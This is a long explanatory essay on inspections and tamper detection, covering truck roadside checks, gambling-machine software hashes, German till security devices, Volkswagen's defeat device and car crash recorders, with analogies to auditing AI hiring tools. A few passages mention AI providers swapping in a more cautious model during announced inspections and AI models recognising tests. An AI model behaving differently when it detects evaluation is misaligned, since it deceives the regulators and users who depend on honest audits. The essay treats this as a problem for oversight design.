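Once a year, CVSA concentrates inspections into a three-day campaign called International Roadcheck, which ran from 12 to 14 May in 2026, according to Truckers News' *Roadcheck results* (2026). FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) reports that inspectors carried out 54,575 inspections and put 10,350 vehicles and 3,184 drivers out of service. CVSA puts the out-of-service rates at 19% for vehicles and 5.8% for drivers.

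The vehicle figure is too low because CVSA appears to have divided by all 54,575 inspections, when only 44,047 of them included the vehicle. Dividing by the smaller number gives a rate of 23.5%. The difference is negligible for drivers. Brakes accounted for 39% of the serious vehicle faults. Inspectors issued 17,680 decals.

For drivers, the campaign focused on tampering with electronic logs. CVSA had made tampering a separate ground for an out-of-service order from 1 April, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA’s annual Roadcheck blitz* (2026). Inspectors issued 146 such orders, about one for every 365 driver inspections, and another 266 for traditional false logs.

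The 146 orders show only what inspectors caught and give little idea of how common tampering is. Drivers also knew the dates three months ahead, so those with the most to hide could stay at home. Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations* describes mixed results, with some successes in Arizona and Oregon.

### The government's estimate of lives saved

FMCSA (2017) credits roadside inspections with preventing 9,904 crashes and saving 319 lives in fiscal 2013, the year that ended that September. Its traffic enforcement programme, in which police first stop a truck for a moving violation, gets separate credit for 129 lives. Nobody can count crashes that did not happen, so these figures come from a model with three estimates for each type of violation:

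- the chance that the violation contributes to a crash on a given day of driving
- the number of days for which a repair removes that risk
- the share of violations that carriers correct in time, which is 69.9% for vehicle maintenance and 68.8% for drivers' qualifications

FMCSA multiplies the chance that a fault causes a crash on a given day of driving by the number of days a repair lasts and the share of carriers that make the repair. If a worn part causes a crash once in 100,000 days of driving, a repair lasts 30 days, and 70% of carriers make it, the model counts 0.00021 prevented crashes each time an inspector finds the fault, or 21 for every 100,000 finds. FMCSA adds up the prevented crashes for all violations and uses the national average number of deaths per crash to estimate how many deaths were prevented.

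This method cannot show that inspections fail, because it assumes that correcting violations prevents crashes. If drivers became more careless after an inspection, the model would still produce an estimate of lives saved. Its results also depend heavily on the crash risks, which are hard to measure. An older edition of the *Roadside Inspection and Traffic Enforcement Effectiveness Annual Report* states that the model then in use lacked data on how much vehicle defects and driver errors contribute to crashes, and relied partly on expert judgement.

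Other estimates vary widely. A report by the National Academies cites an estimate of 534 lives saved in 2003, from an earlier version of the government's model. Academic researchers compared violations with the causes found in crash investigations and estimated that only 80 fatal crashes were prevented in 2007, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2014). Their figure may be too low because it leaves out the maintenance that carriers do because they expect inspections.

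Situmorang compares carriers, which avoids assumptions about individual violations. Carriers with more inspections per truck in one year tended to have a larger fall in crashes the next. This implied that inspections prevented about 10,100 crashes in the year from July 2021 but only 4,200 in the year before, although no obvious change in the programme was large enough to explain the difference. The comparison is also biased, because crashes often lead to inspections, and a carrier that has had an unusually bad year will probably have fewer crashes the next, whether or not anyone inspects its trucks.

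The evidence is stronger that inspectors take the right trucks off the road. *Why Enforcement Matters* (Teoh, 2025) reports that trucks with defects serious enough for an out-of-service order had more than four times the crash risk of other trucks, and that drivers with serious logbook violations had a 50% higher risk. Some of the difference may arise because companies that neglect brakes are also less safe in other ways, but the bad brakes very likely contribute.

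### More crashes after an inspection

Liang found that trucks crashed more often after a weigh-station inspection than before it. The study links US inspection and crash records from 1996 to 2018 by each truck's identification number. It then compares each truck's crashes in the 14 days before an inspection with its crashes in the 14 days starting with the inspection. The average was 6.37 crashes per 100,000 trucks per day, and the rate was 2.84 higher after an inspection, a rise of 44.6%.

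Liang argues that drivers speed more, drive longer and check their trucks less because they know another inspection is unlikely soon. Crashes that involved only the truck rose by 74.9%, compared with 28.6% for collisions with other moving vehicles. The increase faded over 12 months. Liang estimates 1,803 extra crashes a year, at a cost of about $1.6 billion.

Several checks support the finding:

- Crash rates were flat during the two weeks before the inspection, so the rise did not begin earlier.
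- Liang shuffled the inspection dates of 205,423 trucks 500 times, and the false dates produced no rise on average.
- The rise was nearly the same, 44.5%, among firms with one truck and one driver, where a change of driver could not explain it.
- Inspections took place on slightly drier days than usual, and controlling for traffic made almost no difference.
- Liang excluded trucks that officers had inspected within 18 hours after a crash, since in those cases the crash may have caused the inspection.

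The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the rise. Liang gives the chance of another inspection as 1.3% within a week, 8.9% within 13 weeks and 19.9% within a year, and contrasts the 1.3% with a chance of more than 15% before an inspection. But these are cumulative chances over different lengths of time. A steady chance of 1.3% a week would add up to about 16% in 13 weeks and 49% in a year. The actual totals are lower, so on average the weekly chance fell after the first week instead of recovering. These figures therefore do not show the drop that drivers are supposed to exploit, although trucks on heavily patrolled routes may account for many of the early repeat inspections and hide a drop for other trucks.

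Another difficulty is that a badly wrecked truck cannot reach a weigh station a few days later. Every truck in the sample did reach one, so the days before an inspection should contain few bad crashes however people drive, while the days after it can contain any number. This alone would produce a jump in crashes, and the jump would be largest for crashes that damage the truck itself, which is the pattern Liang found. Fatal crashes rose from an average of 15 per two-day period to 52.

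Liang repeated the analysis without serious crashes and still found a rise of 45.6%. But even the less serious crashes in the federal data generally involve an injury that needs treatment away from the scene or a vehicle that needs a tow. Shuffling the dates doesn't solve the problem either, because a random date can fall while the truck is in the repair shop. One result from Texas favours Liang, because crashes there that were not due to the truck or its driver showed no significant rise after inspections, even though those crashes would also have kept damaged trucks away from weigh stations.

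The differences between states are the more convincing evidence that drivers respond to predictability, because wrecked trucks are missing from weigh stations in every state. Liang estimates that crashes rise by 52% after an inspection in states with the most regular weekly schedules and fall by 6% in states with the most irregular ones. Liang does not conclude that states should stop inspecting trucks. The 1,803 extra crashes are measured against the same trucks' earlier crash rates, so they don't show what would happen without inspections. About 20% of inspections also take a dangerous truck or driver off the road.

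The study does not seem to have been published in a journal. Peking University still lists it among Liang's working papers, but that page shows no publications after 2020 and may be out of date.

### Announced campaigns

Announcing Roadcheck months ahead does not appear to be a mistake, even though predictable inspections could make drivers careless. In *How do trucking companies respond to announced versus unannounced safety crackdowns?* (2023), Balthrop and Alex Scott used nearly 10 million inspections from 2012 to 2016 to compare announced campaigns with surprise ones. Companies for which compliance was cheap, or staying off the road was expensive, improved before and during the announced campaigns. Compliance did not change in response to surprise campaigns.

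The gains were small and lasted for weeks. Gordon (2022), in *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz*, reports that vehicle violations fell by 1.8% over the two months around an announced equipment campaign. Driver violations fell by 1.2% over the two weeks around a campaign on driving hours. During the campaigns, 14 to 16% of one-truck firms stayed home. An earlier version of the study had put this share at about 5%, according to Trucknews' *Announced truck inspection blitzes make lasting gains, researchers say*.

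Balthrop and Scott still favour announcements, because large fleets cannot stop work for three days and the largest 1% of carriers drove 59% of the miles in 2016. Their study counted violations around a publicly announced campaign, whereas Liang counted crashes after a truck's own inspection. A surprise campaign can hardly change how people prepare, since they don't know it is coming.

Surprise inspections are better than announced ones for finding out what normally goes on. In *Inspection regimes and regulatory compliance* (2018), surprise inspections of restaurants in Los Angeles detected 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more of the most serious ones. Surprise matters more for AI than for trucks, because a carrier that replaces its brake pads for Roadcheck has better brakes for months afterwards, while an AI provider could switch to a more cautious model for three days and then switch back.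 An announced inspection of AI would therefore need logs from before the announcement.

### A randomised test in workplaces

None of the trucking studies could assign inspections by lottery, but California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

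Random selection removes the main problem in the trucking data, which is that inspectors stop bad trucks more often. This is the best evidence here that a government inspection can itself prevent harm. It doesn't settle the argument about trucks, because a factory, unlike a truck, stays where it is, and an inspector can return to see whether the employer has fixed a hazard. A company that uses an AI hiring tool is more like the factory. An agency that began inspecting such companies could also choose the first few hundred by lottery to learn whether its visits did any good.

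### When a violation pays

Liang relies on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of deterrence. In its simplest form, a violation pays if the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose that driving beyond the legal hours earns an owner an extra $200 a day and the fine is $5,000. An owner who cares only about money will break the law if the daily chance of getting caught is below 200 divided by 5,000, or 4%.

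Actual inspection rates are far lower. A 1.3% chance of inspection in a week is about 0.19% a day, so the expected fine is a little over $9, against a gain of $200. At that rate, the fine would have to be about $107,000 to deter the owner. For a $5,000 fine to work, the chance would have to be 4% a day, and inspectors would have to stop nearly two-thirds of trucks at least once in every 25 working days. Even Roadcheck's rate is too low. Balthrop thinks that between 1 and 3 million trucks are on the road on a given day, so Roadcheck's 18,000 or so daily inspections would give each truck a less than 2% chance of being inspected.

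The chance of an inspection is also higher than the chance of getting caught. If inspectors recognise only half of the false logs they see, they need to stop 8% of trucks a day for the same deterrence. This makes better detection as valuable as more inspectors, at least for violations they often miss.

Most carriers obey most rules, partly because a violation can bring more than a fine. An out-of-service order can cost a carrier a day's income, and a bad record brings more inspections and higher insurance premiums. Large fleets also have a reputation to protect, which helps explain why they prepare for Roadcheck even though any one truck is unlikely to be inspected.

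An AI provider could be easier to deter than a truck owner because many customers use the same product. If 1,000 employers use one hiring tool and each has a 0.1% chance of a visit on a given day, there is about a 63% chance that officials visit at least one of them that day. Any fault they find probably affects the other employers too. This argument holds only if the employers run the same version, officials share their results, and the penalty falls on the provider as well as the employer.

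### Inspection without a warrant

American officers don't need a warrant for these truck inspections, and they generally don't need to suspect a particular fault. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so officials who want to search the private parts of a business normally need a judge's approval. The Supreme Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, reasoning that people who enter such a business know it is subject to inspection.

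The leading case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), concerned a junkyard in Brooklyn that dismantled cars. Police officers arrived without a warrant and asked for the owner's licence and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They checked the identification numbers of cars and parts in the yard and found that some were stolen. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

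1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work, for instance because a delay would let owners hide the evidence.
3. The law must do the work of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

Federal appeals courts, including the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Fort* (2001), have applied this reasoning to commercial trucking. Trucks fit the conditions well because they can kill people, they leave the area within hours, and detailed rules specify what an inspection covers, for both the driver and the officer.

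*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) set a limit that matters more for AI. The city required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four, because owners could not have a neutral person review the demand before they faced a penalty. The Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards), and it refused to add hotels. Most businesses, like hotels, need licences and must follow many rules, and the Court saw nothing inherently dangerous in running a hotel.

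Companies that make or use AI would probably fail this test today. AI is a technique that employers, shops and hospitals use for different purposes, and it has no long history of licensing and inspection. A log of applicants' scores closely resembles a hotel register. A city could require employers to keep the log, but under *Patel* it would have to offer an employer some form of review before punishing the employer for refusing to hand it over on the spot.

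Congress or a state could try to make a narrow class of AI systems, such as the most powerful models, closely regulated, with licences and a defined inspection. Courts would then have to decide whether the danger to the public was clear enough. The argument is easier to make where AI enters an industry that officials may already inspect, as with driverless trucks or machines in mines.

The need for a warrant is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because inspectors don't always have to suspect a specific violation to get one. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses entry, but can get one by showing that they chose the workplace under a neutral plan. A lottery like California's could therefore give an agency both a lawful basis for its visits and a way to measure their effect.

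Delay is the greater risk, because it gives a company time to alter its records. The *Patel* majority suggested that police could guard a hotel's register while a judge considered the owner's objection, but an official can't guard a log on a server in another country. If a regulator already held the log's daily hashes, the official could wait for the judge, because any later change to the hashed records would be detectable.

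Officials can do some checks without a warrant. They can look at a system if the employer invites them to, and they can generally use anything the company offers to the public, as a customer would. They can test a chatbot on a shop's website this way, but a recruiter has to open the page of applicants' scores for them.

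## Standard ports on machines, 1990s to 2026

An official with the right to inspect a machine still needs a practical way to find out what it has been doing. Since the 1990s, governments have required the makers of cars, gambling machines and cash registers to build in a standard query interface, a port or protocol through which any authorised official can retrieve the same kinds of data from any maker's product. European police, for example, now read tachographs by radio. Officials get the data within minutes and without help from the company's staff, but the maker usually wrote the software that supplies it.

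### The diagnostic port in cars

New cars sold in the United States since the 1996 model year have a 16-pin socket near the steering wheel. It connects to the on-board diagnostic system (OBD), software that monitors the emission controls and turns on a dashboard warning lamp when something fails. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) developed the requirements, and federal rules extended them to the whole country. SAE, an association of automotive engineers, wrote the standards for the plug, the diagnostic requests and the fault codes. On any make of car, for example, code P0420 means the catalytic converter is cleaning the exhaust less well than it should.

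The system tests the emission controls while someone drives the car. To test the catalytic converter, it compares readings from oxygen sensors in front of and behind the converter. If the two readings rise and fall together, the converter has probably stopped working. Many of these tests run only in particular conditions, such as at a steady speed with a warm engine, so each test has a readiness flag that shows whether it has finished.

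In 1996 the EPA, the US Environmental Protection Agency, made a check of this system part of the emissions inspections that many states require. The procedure is in the eCFR's *Emission Control System Performance Warranty Tests* (2014), part of the online edition of US federal regulations:

1. The inspector plugs a tester into the socket with the engine running.
2. The tester sends a status request. The reply contains the readiness flags, the number of stored fault codes and whether the car's computer has switched on the warning lamp.
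3. If self-tests are unfinished, the driver must drive some more and come back. Cars from 2001 onwards may have one unfinished test, and cars from 1996 to 2000 may have two.
4. If the computer has switched on the lamp, the tester collects the fault codes, repeating the request until it has as many as the first reply announced. The car fails.
5. The inspector also turns the key with the engine off and looks to see whether the lamp lights up.

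These steps defeat the simplest tricks. A driver can erase the fault codes with a cheap scanner or by disconnecting the battery, but that also resets the readiness flags. A car fails if its lamp never lights, so removing the bulb doesn't help, and it also fails if its diagnostic socket is missing or damaged. Dishonest inspectors sometimes plug the tester into a different car that they know will pass, which is called clean scanning. Many states now look for this by comparing the identification number the car transmits with the number of the car that should be under test.

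Inspectors don't need to interpret a car's trouble codes. EPA's *Amendments to Vehicle Inspection Maintenance Program Requirements* (2001) simplified the list of codes that fail a car to any code that turns on the dashboard warning lamp. If the lamp is off, the car passes even with codes in its memory.

The test tells an inspector in a few minutes whether the car's software has detected a fault, but it does not measure the exhaust. For many faults, the lamp is supposed to come on when emissions could exceed about one and a half times the legal limit, which the software infers from other sensors. The inspector has to trust the manufacturer that the software would detect a fault if there were one.

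### Software checks on gambling machines

The software in a slot machine determines the odds, so someone can cheat the player or the casino by making a small change to it. Playing a few games won't reveal the change, so regulators compare the hash of the installed software with the hash of the version they approved.

The manufacturer of a casino machine first sends its software to a test laboratory, which checks it against local rules and records its hash. Later, a government agent connects a laptop to the machine on the casino floor and requests the hash of the installed software. The protocol for this is the Game Authentication Terminal, or GAT. According to Toms's *GAT* (2023), the protocol belongs to the Gaming Standards Association, an industry body whose members include most manufacturers, some regulators and Toms's employer, the laboratory GLI. The association wrote the format, and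 regulators then made it compulsory.

Agents used to shut down the machine, remove the storage that held the game, test it on separate equipment, put it back and reseal the compartment. With GAT, an agent can start the calculation on a whole row of machines and then go back to collect the results. The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* requires the port to be inside the locked cabinet but outside the separate compartment that protects the game's processor. The check may take no more than 20 minutes and must not require a restart. In Ontario, AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* also requires machines to list the name, version and hash of all critical software.

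A weakness of this method is that the machine calculates its own hash, so a hacker could program it to return the right answer. Toms considers this objection and replies that the laboratory's tools verified the software, including the part that calculates hashes, before anyone installed it. But a hacker could change the software afterwards. Toms's suggestion to test software on outside equipment whenever a machine goes out of service is more convincing.

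Nevada's rules used to deal with this problem in some detail. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2016) contained three defences for machines with alterable storage:

- The machine had to accept a key chosen by the user and mix it into the hash calculation. With a new key, a false program could not simply repeat an answer it had stored.
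- The code that extracted the hash had to be in memory that nobody could alter while it was installed in the machine.
- The machine had to search its unused storage for unexpected programs or data. Otherwise a false program could keep a copy of the approved software there and calculate the correct hash from the copy.

A new key also takes more work, because someone has to calculate the expected answer from a trusted copy of the software. Toms calls jurisdictions that require a non-standard key "rare". Where agents always use the standard key, a false program can store the right answer.

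Nevada replaced these rules on 26 February 2026. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) requires support for GAT and keeps the keyed hash and the search for unexpected programs. It no longer requires the code for on-demand checks to be in unalterable memory. The Board's *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), a marked-up draft from January, strikes out this requirement and the 20-minute limit. The stated purpose was to modernise the rules and align them with other national standards.

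The rules for games that run partly on a server are more relevant to AI. The server must check its own programs against the approved versions at least once every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days. It must also log who changed a program, when and why, and nobody may get administrator access without a second person taking part. A visiting agent can therefore find out what the server was running the previous week, provided the log is accurate.

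The new standard still requires SHA-1, an old hash method. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An outsider has no known practical way to make a file that matches the hash of existing software, but a dishonest maker might be able to prepare two versions with the same hash and submit only the harmless one. Some regulators accept even weaker methods. Training slides from the US regulator of tribal casinos, NIGC (2017), list simple checksums alongside modern hashes. A programmer can easily alter a file without changing its checksum.

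Inspectors can also tamper with machines. Ron Harris, who worked for the Nevada Gaming Control Board, pleaded guilty in August 1996 to four counts of slot cheating, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Harris chronology*. He later received a seven-year prison sentence. By later accounts, Harris had altered the equipment that field agents used to check machines, so that an inspection installed the cheating program. A regulator therefore has to protect its test equipment as carefully as it protects the machines.

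A matching hash shows only that the machine has the approved software. If the laboratory missed a flaw in that software, every machine with the flaw will still pass the hash check. For games that involve skill, Nevada also requires the machine to compare, every 10,000 games, the share of wagers it paid back with the share it should pay back in theory. If the two differ by more than 4 percentage points three times in a row, the machine must stop. For example, a game that should return 92% of wagers would shut down after three consecutive results of 87%.

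### Germany's cash registers

German tax officials may visit a shop or restaurant unannounced during business hours to check how it records cash. This visit, the *Kassen-Nachschau*, has existed since 2018, according to Haufe's *Kassen-Nachschau*. PwC Deutschland's *Voraussetzungen für den Übergang zur Außenprüfung bei einer Kassen-Nachschau* (2023) describes a restaurant case in which the Hamburg tax court confirmed that officials do not have to give a reason for the visit.

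The law behind these visits was a response to tills that let owners delete sales without a trace. Since 2020, with transition periods, electronic tills have needed a certified security device that signs each transaction. The federal office for information security sets the requirements for the device and the tax administration defines a common format for the till's data, so the till's maker controls neither.

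*Neufassung des Anwendungserlasses zu § 146a AO* (2023), a decree from the German finance ministry, describes how the device works. When a cashier begins a transaction, the device assigns it the next number in sequence, advances a counter and produces a signature. When the transaction ends, the device records the time, advances the counter again and signs the result. A waiter who takes cash and then cancels the sale therefore leaves a numbered record. If the records go from transaction 4,812 to 4,814, the official knows one is missing. Training entries and abandoned receipts also go through the device, because either could otherwise hide a real sale.

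During a visit, the official can ask for one export of the signed records and the certificates needed to verify them, and another of all the till's data in the common format. A business must keep its till data for eight years, according to the Landesamt für Steuern Niedersachsen's *Merkblatt Kassenführung*. The printed receipt includes the transaction number, counter and signature, often as a QR code, so an official can check it without touching the till.

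The signed records include a total for each payment method, so the official can compare the cash total with the money in the drawer. Suppose a café started the day with €200 in the drawer and has signed cash sales of €640. The drawer should contain €840. If it contains €1,010, the owner has to explain the extra €170. The official may also have bought a coffee before identifying themselves, and can look for that sale in the export.

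A sale that nobody enters in the till leaves no record and no gap in the numbering. Test purchases and cash counts are useful because they do not depend on the till, but an owner who pockets the money straight away can still pass a cash count. A business may keep using its till while the security device is broken, as long as it documents the failure, has the device repaired promptly and makes the failure recognisable on the receipts. Frequent failures on busy evenings give an official good reason to investigate further.

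Germany also does not require every business to have an electronic till. About 15% of visits concern open cash drawers, which have no log. The governing parties agreed to make electronic tills compulsory from January 2027 for businesses with a turnover above €100,000 and to abolish the duty to issue receipts. In January 2026 the government was still discussing how to do this. Ending the receipt requirement would make it harder to check a till from the outside, since fewer customers would hold signed receipts.

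The largest problem is that officials make too few visits. The Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, reported in 2025 that officials were supposed to visit 2.4% of businesses a year, or about 190,000, but visited only about 15,000 in 2023. Some states began with "light" visits in which officials neither checked receipts nor accessed the till's data. The audit office calculated that even at the target rate, a business could expect one visit every 42 years, while German companies last eight to ten years on average.

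The Bundesregierung's *Erfassung elektronischer Aufzeichnungssysteme mit Technischer Sicherheitseinrichtung nach § 146a der Abgabenordnung* (2026), an answer to questions in parliament, shows that tax office visits to businesses rose from 6,536 in 2020 to 19,080 in 2024. With 7.8 million businesses, that still meant about one visit per business every 400 years. Since 2025, businesses have had to register their tills, and tax offices use the register to choose whom to visit. The government says it cannot estimate how much extra tax the system has brought in.

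### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars showed that a maker could pass both the official test and a check through the diagnostic port while breaking the law on the road. The case began in Europe, where diesel cars met increasingly strict limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted far more in traffic. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to test the American versions, which it expected to be cleaner because US limits were stricter. It hoped to use them as an example for Europe.

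The ICCT commissioned engineers at West Virginia University, who published their results in May 2014 as *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They connected each car's exhaust pipe to portable instruments that measured emissions as the car moved. They drove five routes in California, which included motorways, city streets and a mountain road, and also took the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

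The legal limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that amount, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW was generally at or below the limit except on the mountain road, so a car could meet the standard in ordinary driving. Both Volkswagens met the limit in CARB's laboratory.

The large gap between the road and laboratory results led CARB and the EPA to investigate, although the engineers had tested only three cars and had not accused Volkswagen of cheating. A faulty part could have explained high emissions from one of the cars. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. CARB tested the updated cars in 2015, both on the road and with laboratory cycles that differed from the official one, and emissions were still too high. The regulators then refused to approve the company's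 2016 diesels until it explained the results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a defeat device, software that weakens the emission controls outside the test.

According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software used steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running to recognise the test. In a laboratory, a car's driving wheels turn on rollers while the driver follows a published speed pattern and hardly moves the steering wheel. When the software detected a test, the emission controls worked fully. At other times the software reduced their effect, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

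These cars could also pass a state inspection through the diagnostic port, because nothing in them was broken and Volkswagen's own software controlled the warning lamp. Since 2021, California has read a checksum through the port to detect unapproved changes to engine software, and it fails cars that have them. This check would not have caught the defeat device, because the device was part of the software Volkswagen installed at the factory and the checksum would have matched.

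A port reports what its maker programmed it to report, so some measurements have to be taken during normal use. The same applies to AI hiring tools, especially because some AI models can recognise tests. An official could take a résumé that the tool scored last month, resubmit it as a test and compare the two scores. The provider should have to explain any large difference, though it would not prove cheating, because the model may have changed or its scores may vary from run to run.

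### Road tests and Euro 7

A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car in conditions drivers could reasonably expect in normal use. It did not publish the new test patterns, because a maker can't program a car to recognise a test it doesn't know about.

The EU added a compulsory road test, which it had begun to develop before the scandal. A technician drives the car on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, split roughly equally between city, country and motorway, with portable instruments connected to the exhaust. For new models from September 2017, emissions of nitrogen oxides on the road could be up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, which for diesels meant 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. The EU has since cut the allowance to 1.1 times the limit, or 88 milligrams for diesels, for new models from September 2023 and all new cars a year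 later.

Before 2020, the authority that approved a vehicle model was also largely responsible for policing it, and makers could choose among the authorities of different EU countries. Since September 2020, each country has had to check vehicles already on the market. It must make at least one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five. The European Commission can also test vehicles itself and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

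A determined maker might try to detect the road test as well, since a car with instruments hanging from its exhaust pipe is still recognisably being tested. Remote sensing is harder to detect. A roadside device shines light through the exhaust of passing cars and estimates the pollutants from the light the gas absorbs. Each reading lasts less than a second, too short to judge one car that happens to be accelerating, but thousands of readings can show that a particular model is dirty.

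Port data on ordinary driving can also be useful. New cars in the EU have had to record their actual fuel consumption since 2021. The Commission's first analysis, published in 2024, found that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, and plug-in hybrids about 3.5 times as much. The gap for hybrids could arise without cheating, because the official test assumed that owners would charge them much more often than they did.

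The EU's Euro 7 regulation, adopted in 2024, extends this idea to pollutants. Cars must have an on-board monitoring system that tracks emissions, including nitrogen oxides, throughout the car's life, detects when they are too high and warns the driver. The system must also make the data available through the diagnostic port and wirelessly. An inspector would learn how much a car had been emitting in daily use, whereas the older system mainly gives a list of faults it has detected. The maker still supplies the sensors and the software, so Euro 7 keeps the road tests as an independent check.

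The regulation applies to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026, to all new cars and vans from 29 November 2027, and to new types of trucks and buses from 28 May 2028. In early December 2026, most new cars in showrooms therefore still have approvals under the older Euro 6 rules, and inspectors will see very few cars with the new monitor for some time.

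## Crash recorders in cars, 2006 to 2026

Nearly every new car in the United States contains an event recorder, a device or program that keeps a fixed set of data for reconstructing what happened. It is usually part of the computer that controls the airbags. It saves only the few seconds around a crash, whereas a tachograph records a truck driver's whole working day. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has had rules for these recorders since 2006. Its disputes with carmakers concern choices that anyone designing a recorder for AI would also face.

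### From buffer to locked record

While someone drives, the recorder continuously copies readings such as speed and braking into a temporary memory called a rolling buffer. The buffer holds only a few seconds of readings, so new ones replace the oldest. If the car crashes, the recorder adds measurements from the crash itself and saves everything to permanent memory. Because a crash can cut off the battery, capacitors hold enough charge to finish the transfer.

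The recorder triggers when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset fires. Even very hard braking slows a car by only about 5 km/h in that time, so it does not trigger a recording. Hitting a pedestrian may not either, because a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg person at 50 km/h slows by only about 2.4 km/h. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger a recording. NHTSA replied that the trigger was outside the scope of that rule.

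After a frontal airbag deploys, the recorder must lock the record so it can't be changed or deleted. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2011) explains that a side airbag requires a lock only if the recorder measures sideways motion. Locking records without that measurement would fill the memory with frontal data of little use in a side impact, and the owner would have to repair or reset the recorder. In lesser crashes the recorder keeps up to two events. The maker may choose whether a new event replaces an old one when the memory is full.

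Thomas Kowalick, a private citizen, twice asked NHTSA to require a mechanical lock on the diagnostic port, because companies were selling devices that could erase recorder data. NHTSA refused, partly because it had seen no tampering in the crashes it investigated. However, it could have missed tampering. An empty recorder in a car with deployed airbags would look suspicious, but after a minor crash an erased recorder could look just like one that had never triggered. NHTSA also left the method of locking to the makers, and its rule does not require digital signatures like those on tachograph data.

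### The rule of 2006

NHTSA's investigators first used recorder data in 1991, when they needed the manufacturer's help to read each device. They read about 40 recorders from 1991 through 1997. Data collection became automated around 2000, and by 2006 they had files from about 2,700 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006).

The National Transportation Safety Board wanted recorders in all new cars. In 2003 a car had driven into a farmers' market in Santa Monica, California, killing several people, and the board could not determine exactly what the driver had done with the controls. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided not to require recorders, because carmakers were already installing them in an estimated 64% of new light vehicles, and chose to standardise the data instead. In 2012 NHTSA proposed making recorders compulsory, but it withdrew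 the proposal in 2019, when nearly all new cars had them.

The 2006 rule, known as Part 563, therefore applies only if a maker chooses to install a recorder. It took full effect in September 2012. It covers light vehicles that weigh up to 2,495 kg empty, so some heavy electric cars fall outside it. Every recorder it covers must store 15 items:

- the change in the car's speed during the crash, the largest change, and the time at which that occurred
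- the car's speed, the throttle or accelerator position, and whether the brake was on, all for several seconds before the crash
- whether the driver had fastened the seat belt, and whether the airbag warning lamp was on
- the time each of the two front airbags took to deploy
- the ignition count at the time of the crash and again at the download
- the number of the event, the time between two events, and whether the recorder finished writing the file

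The ignition counts help investigators judge what has happened to the car since the crash. If the count has risen by 12, someone has switched the car on 12 times. Investigators can use the last item to spot records that may be incomplete. The rule standardises 30 further items, such as steering and anti-lock braking, but makers may leave most of them out. The recorder does not identify the driver, and the official definition excludes audio and video.

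Under the rule, the recorded data must survive the frontal and side crash tests that cars already have to pass, and must still be readable ten days later. Testers crash the cars with the engine off for safety, so these tests do not cover the throttle or brake readings.

Accuracy was harder to regulate because the deceleration in a severe crash can briefly exceed what the car's sensors can measure. The recorded curve is then cut off at the top, which engineers call clipping. Carmakers said that sensors with a wider range would be less sensitive and might make the airbags work less well. In 2011 NHTSA dropped the accuracy requirement for acceleration but required the recorder's report to indicate when clipping had occurred, so that an investigator can use the rest of the record without trusting the clipped part.

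A standard record is of little use if nobody outside the carmaker can read it. NHTSA first proposed requiring carmakers to publish enough technical information for other companies to build a reading tool. After carmakers objected, it required them only to ensure that a tool was on sale within 90 days of a vehicle's first sale, for example by licensing a supplier. Investigators no longer need the carmaker's staff, but they still depend on software that the carmaker supplied or licensed.

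### From 5 seconds to 20

Until now, recorders have had to keep the last 5 seconds before a crash, at two readings a second. In December 2015 Congress told NHTSA to find out how long the recording should be and then change the rule. NHTSA commissioned a study from Virginia Tech, and in December 2024 it raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second.

The old 5-second recording, at 2 readings a second, contains 11 readings of each item, including the first. The new 20-second recording, at 10 readings a second, contains 201. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 14 metres between readings at the old rate and 3 metres at the new one, and the recording now covers about the last 560 metres before the crash instead of the last 140. The old recording can miss a tap on the brake that lasts less than half a second. The longer recording can also include the approach to a crossroads,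 and an investigator who has information about the traffic lights could use it to work out whether the driver ran a red light.

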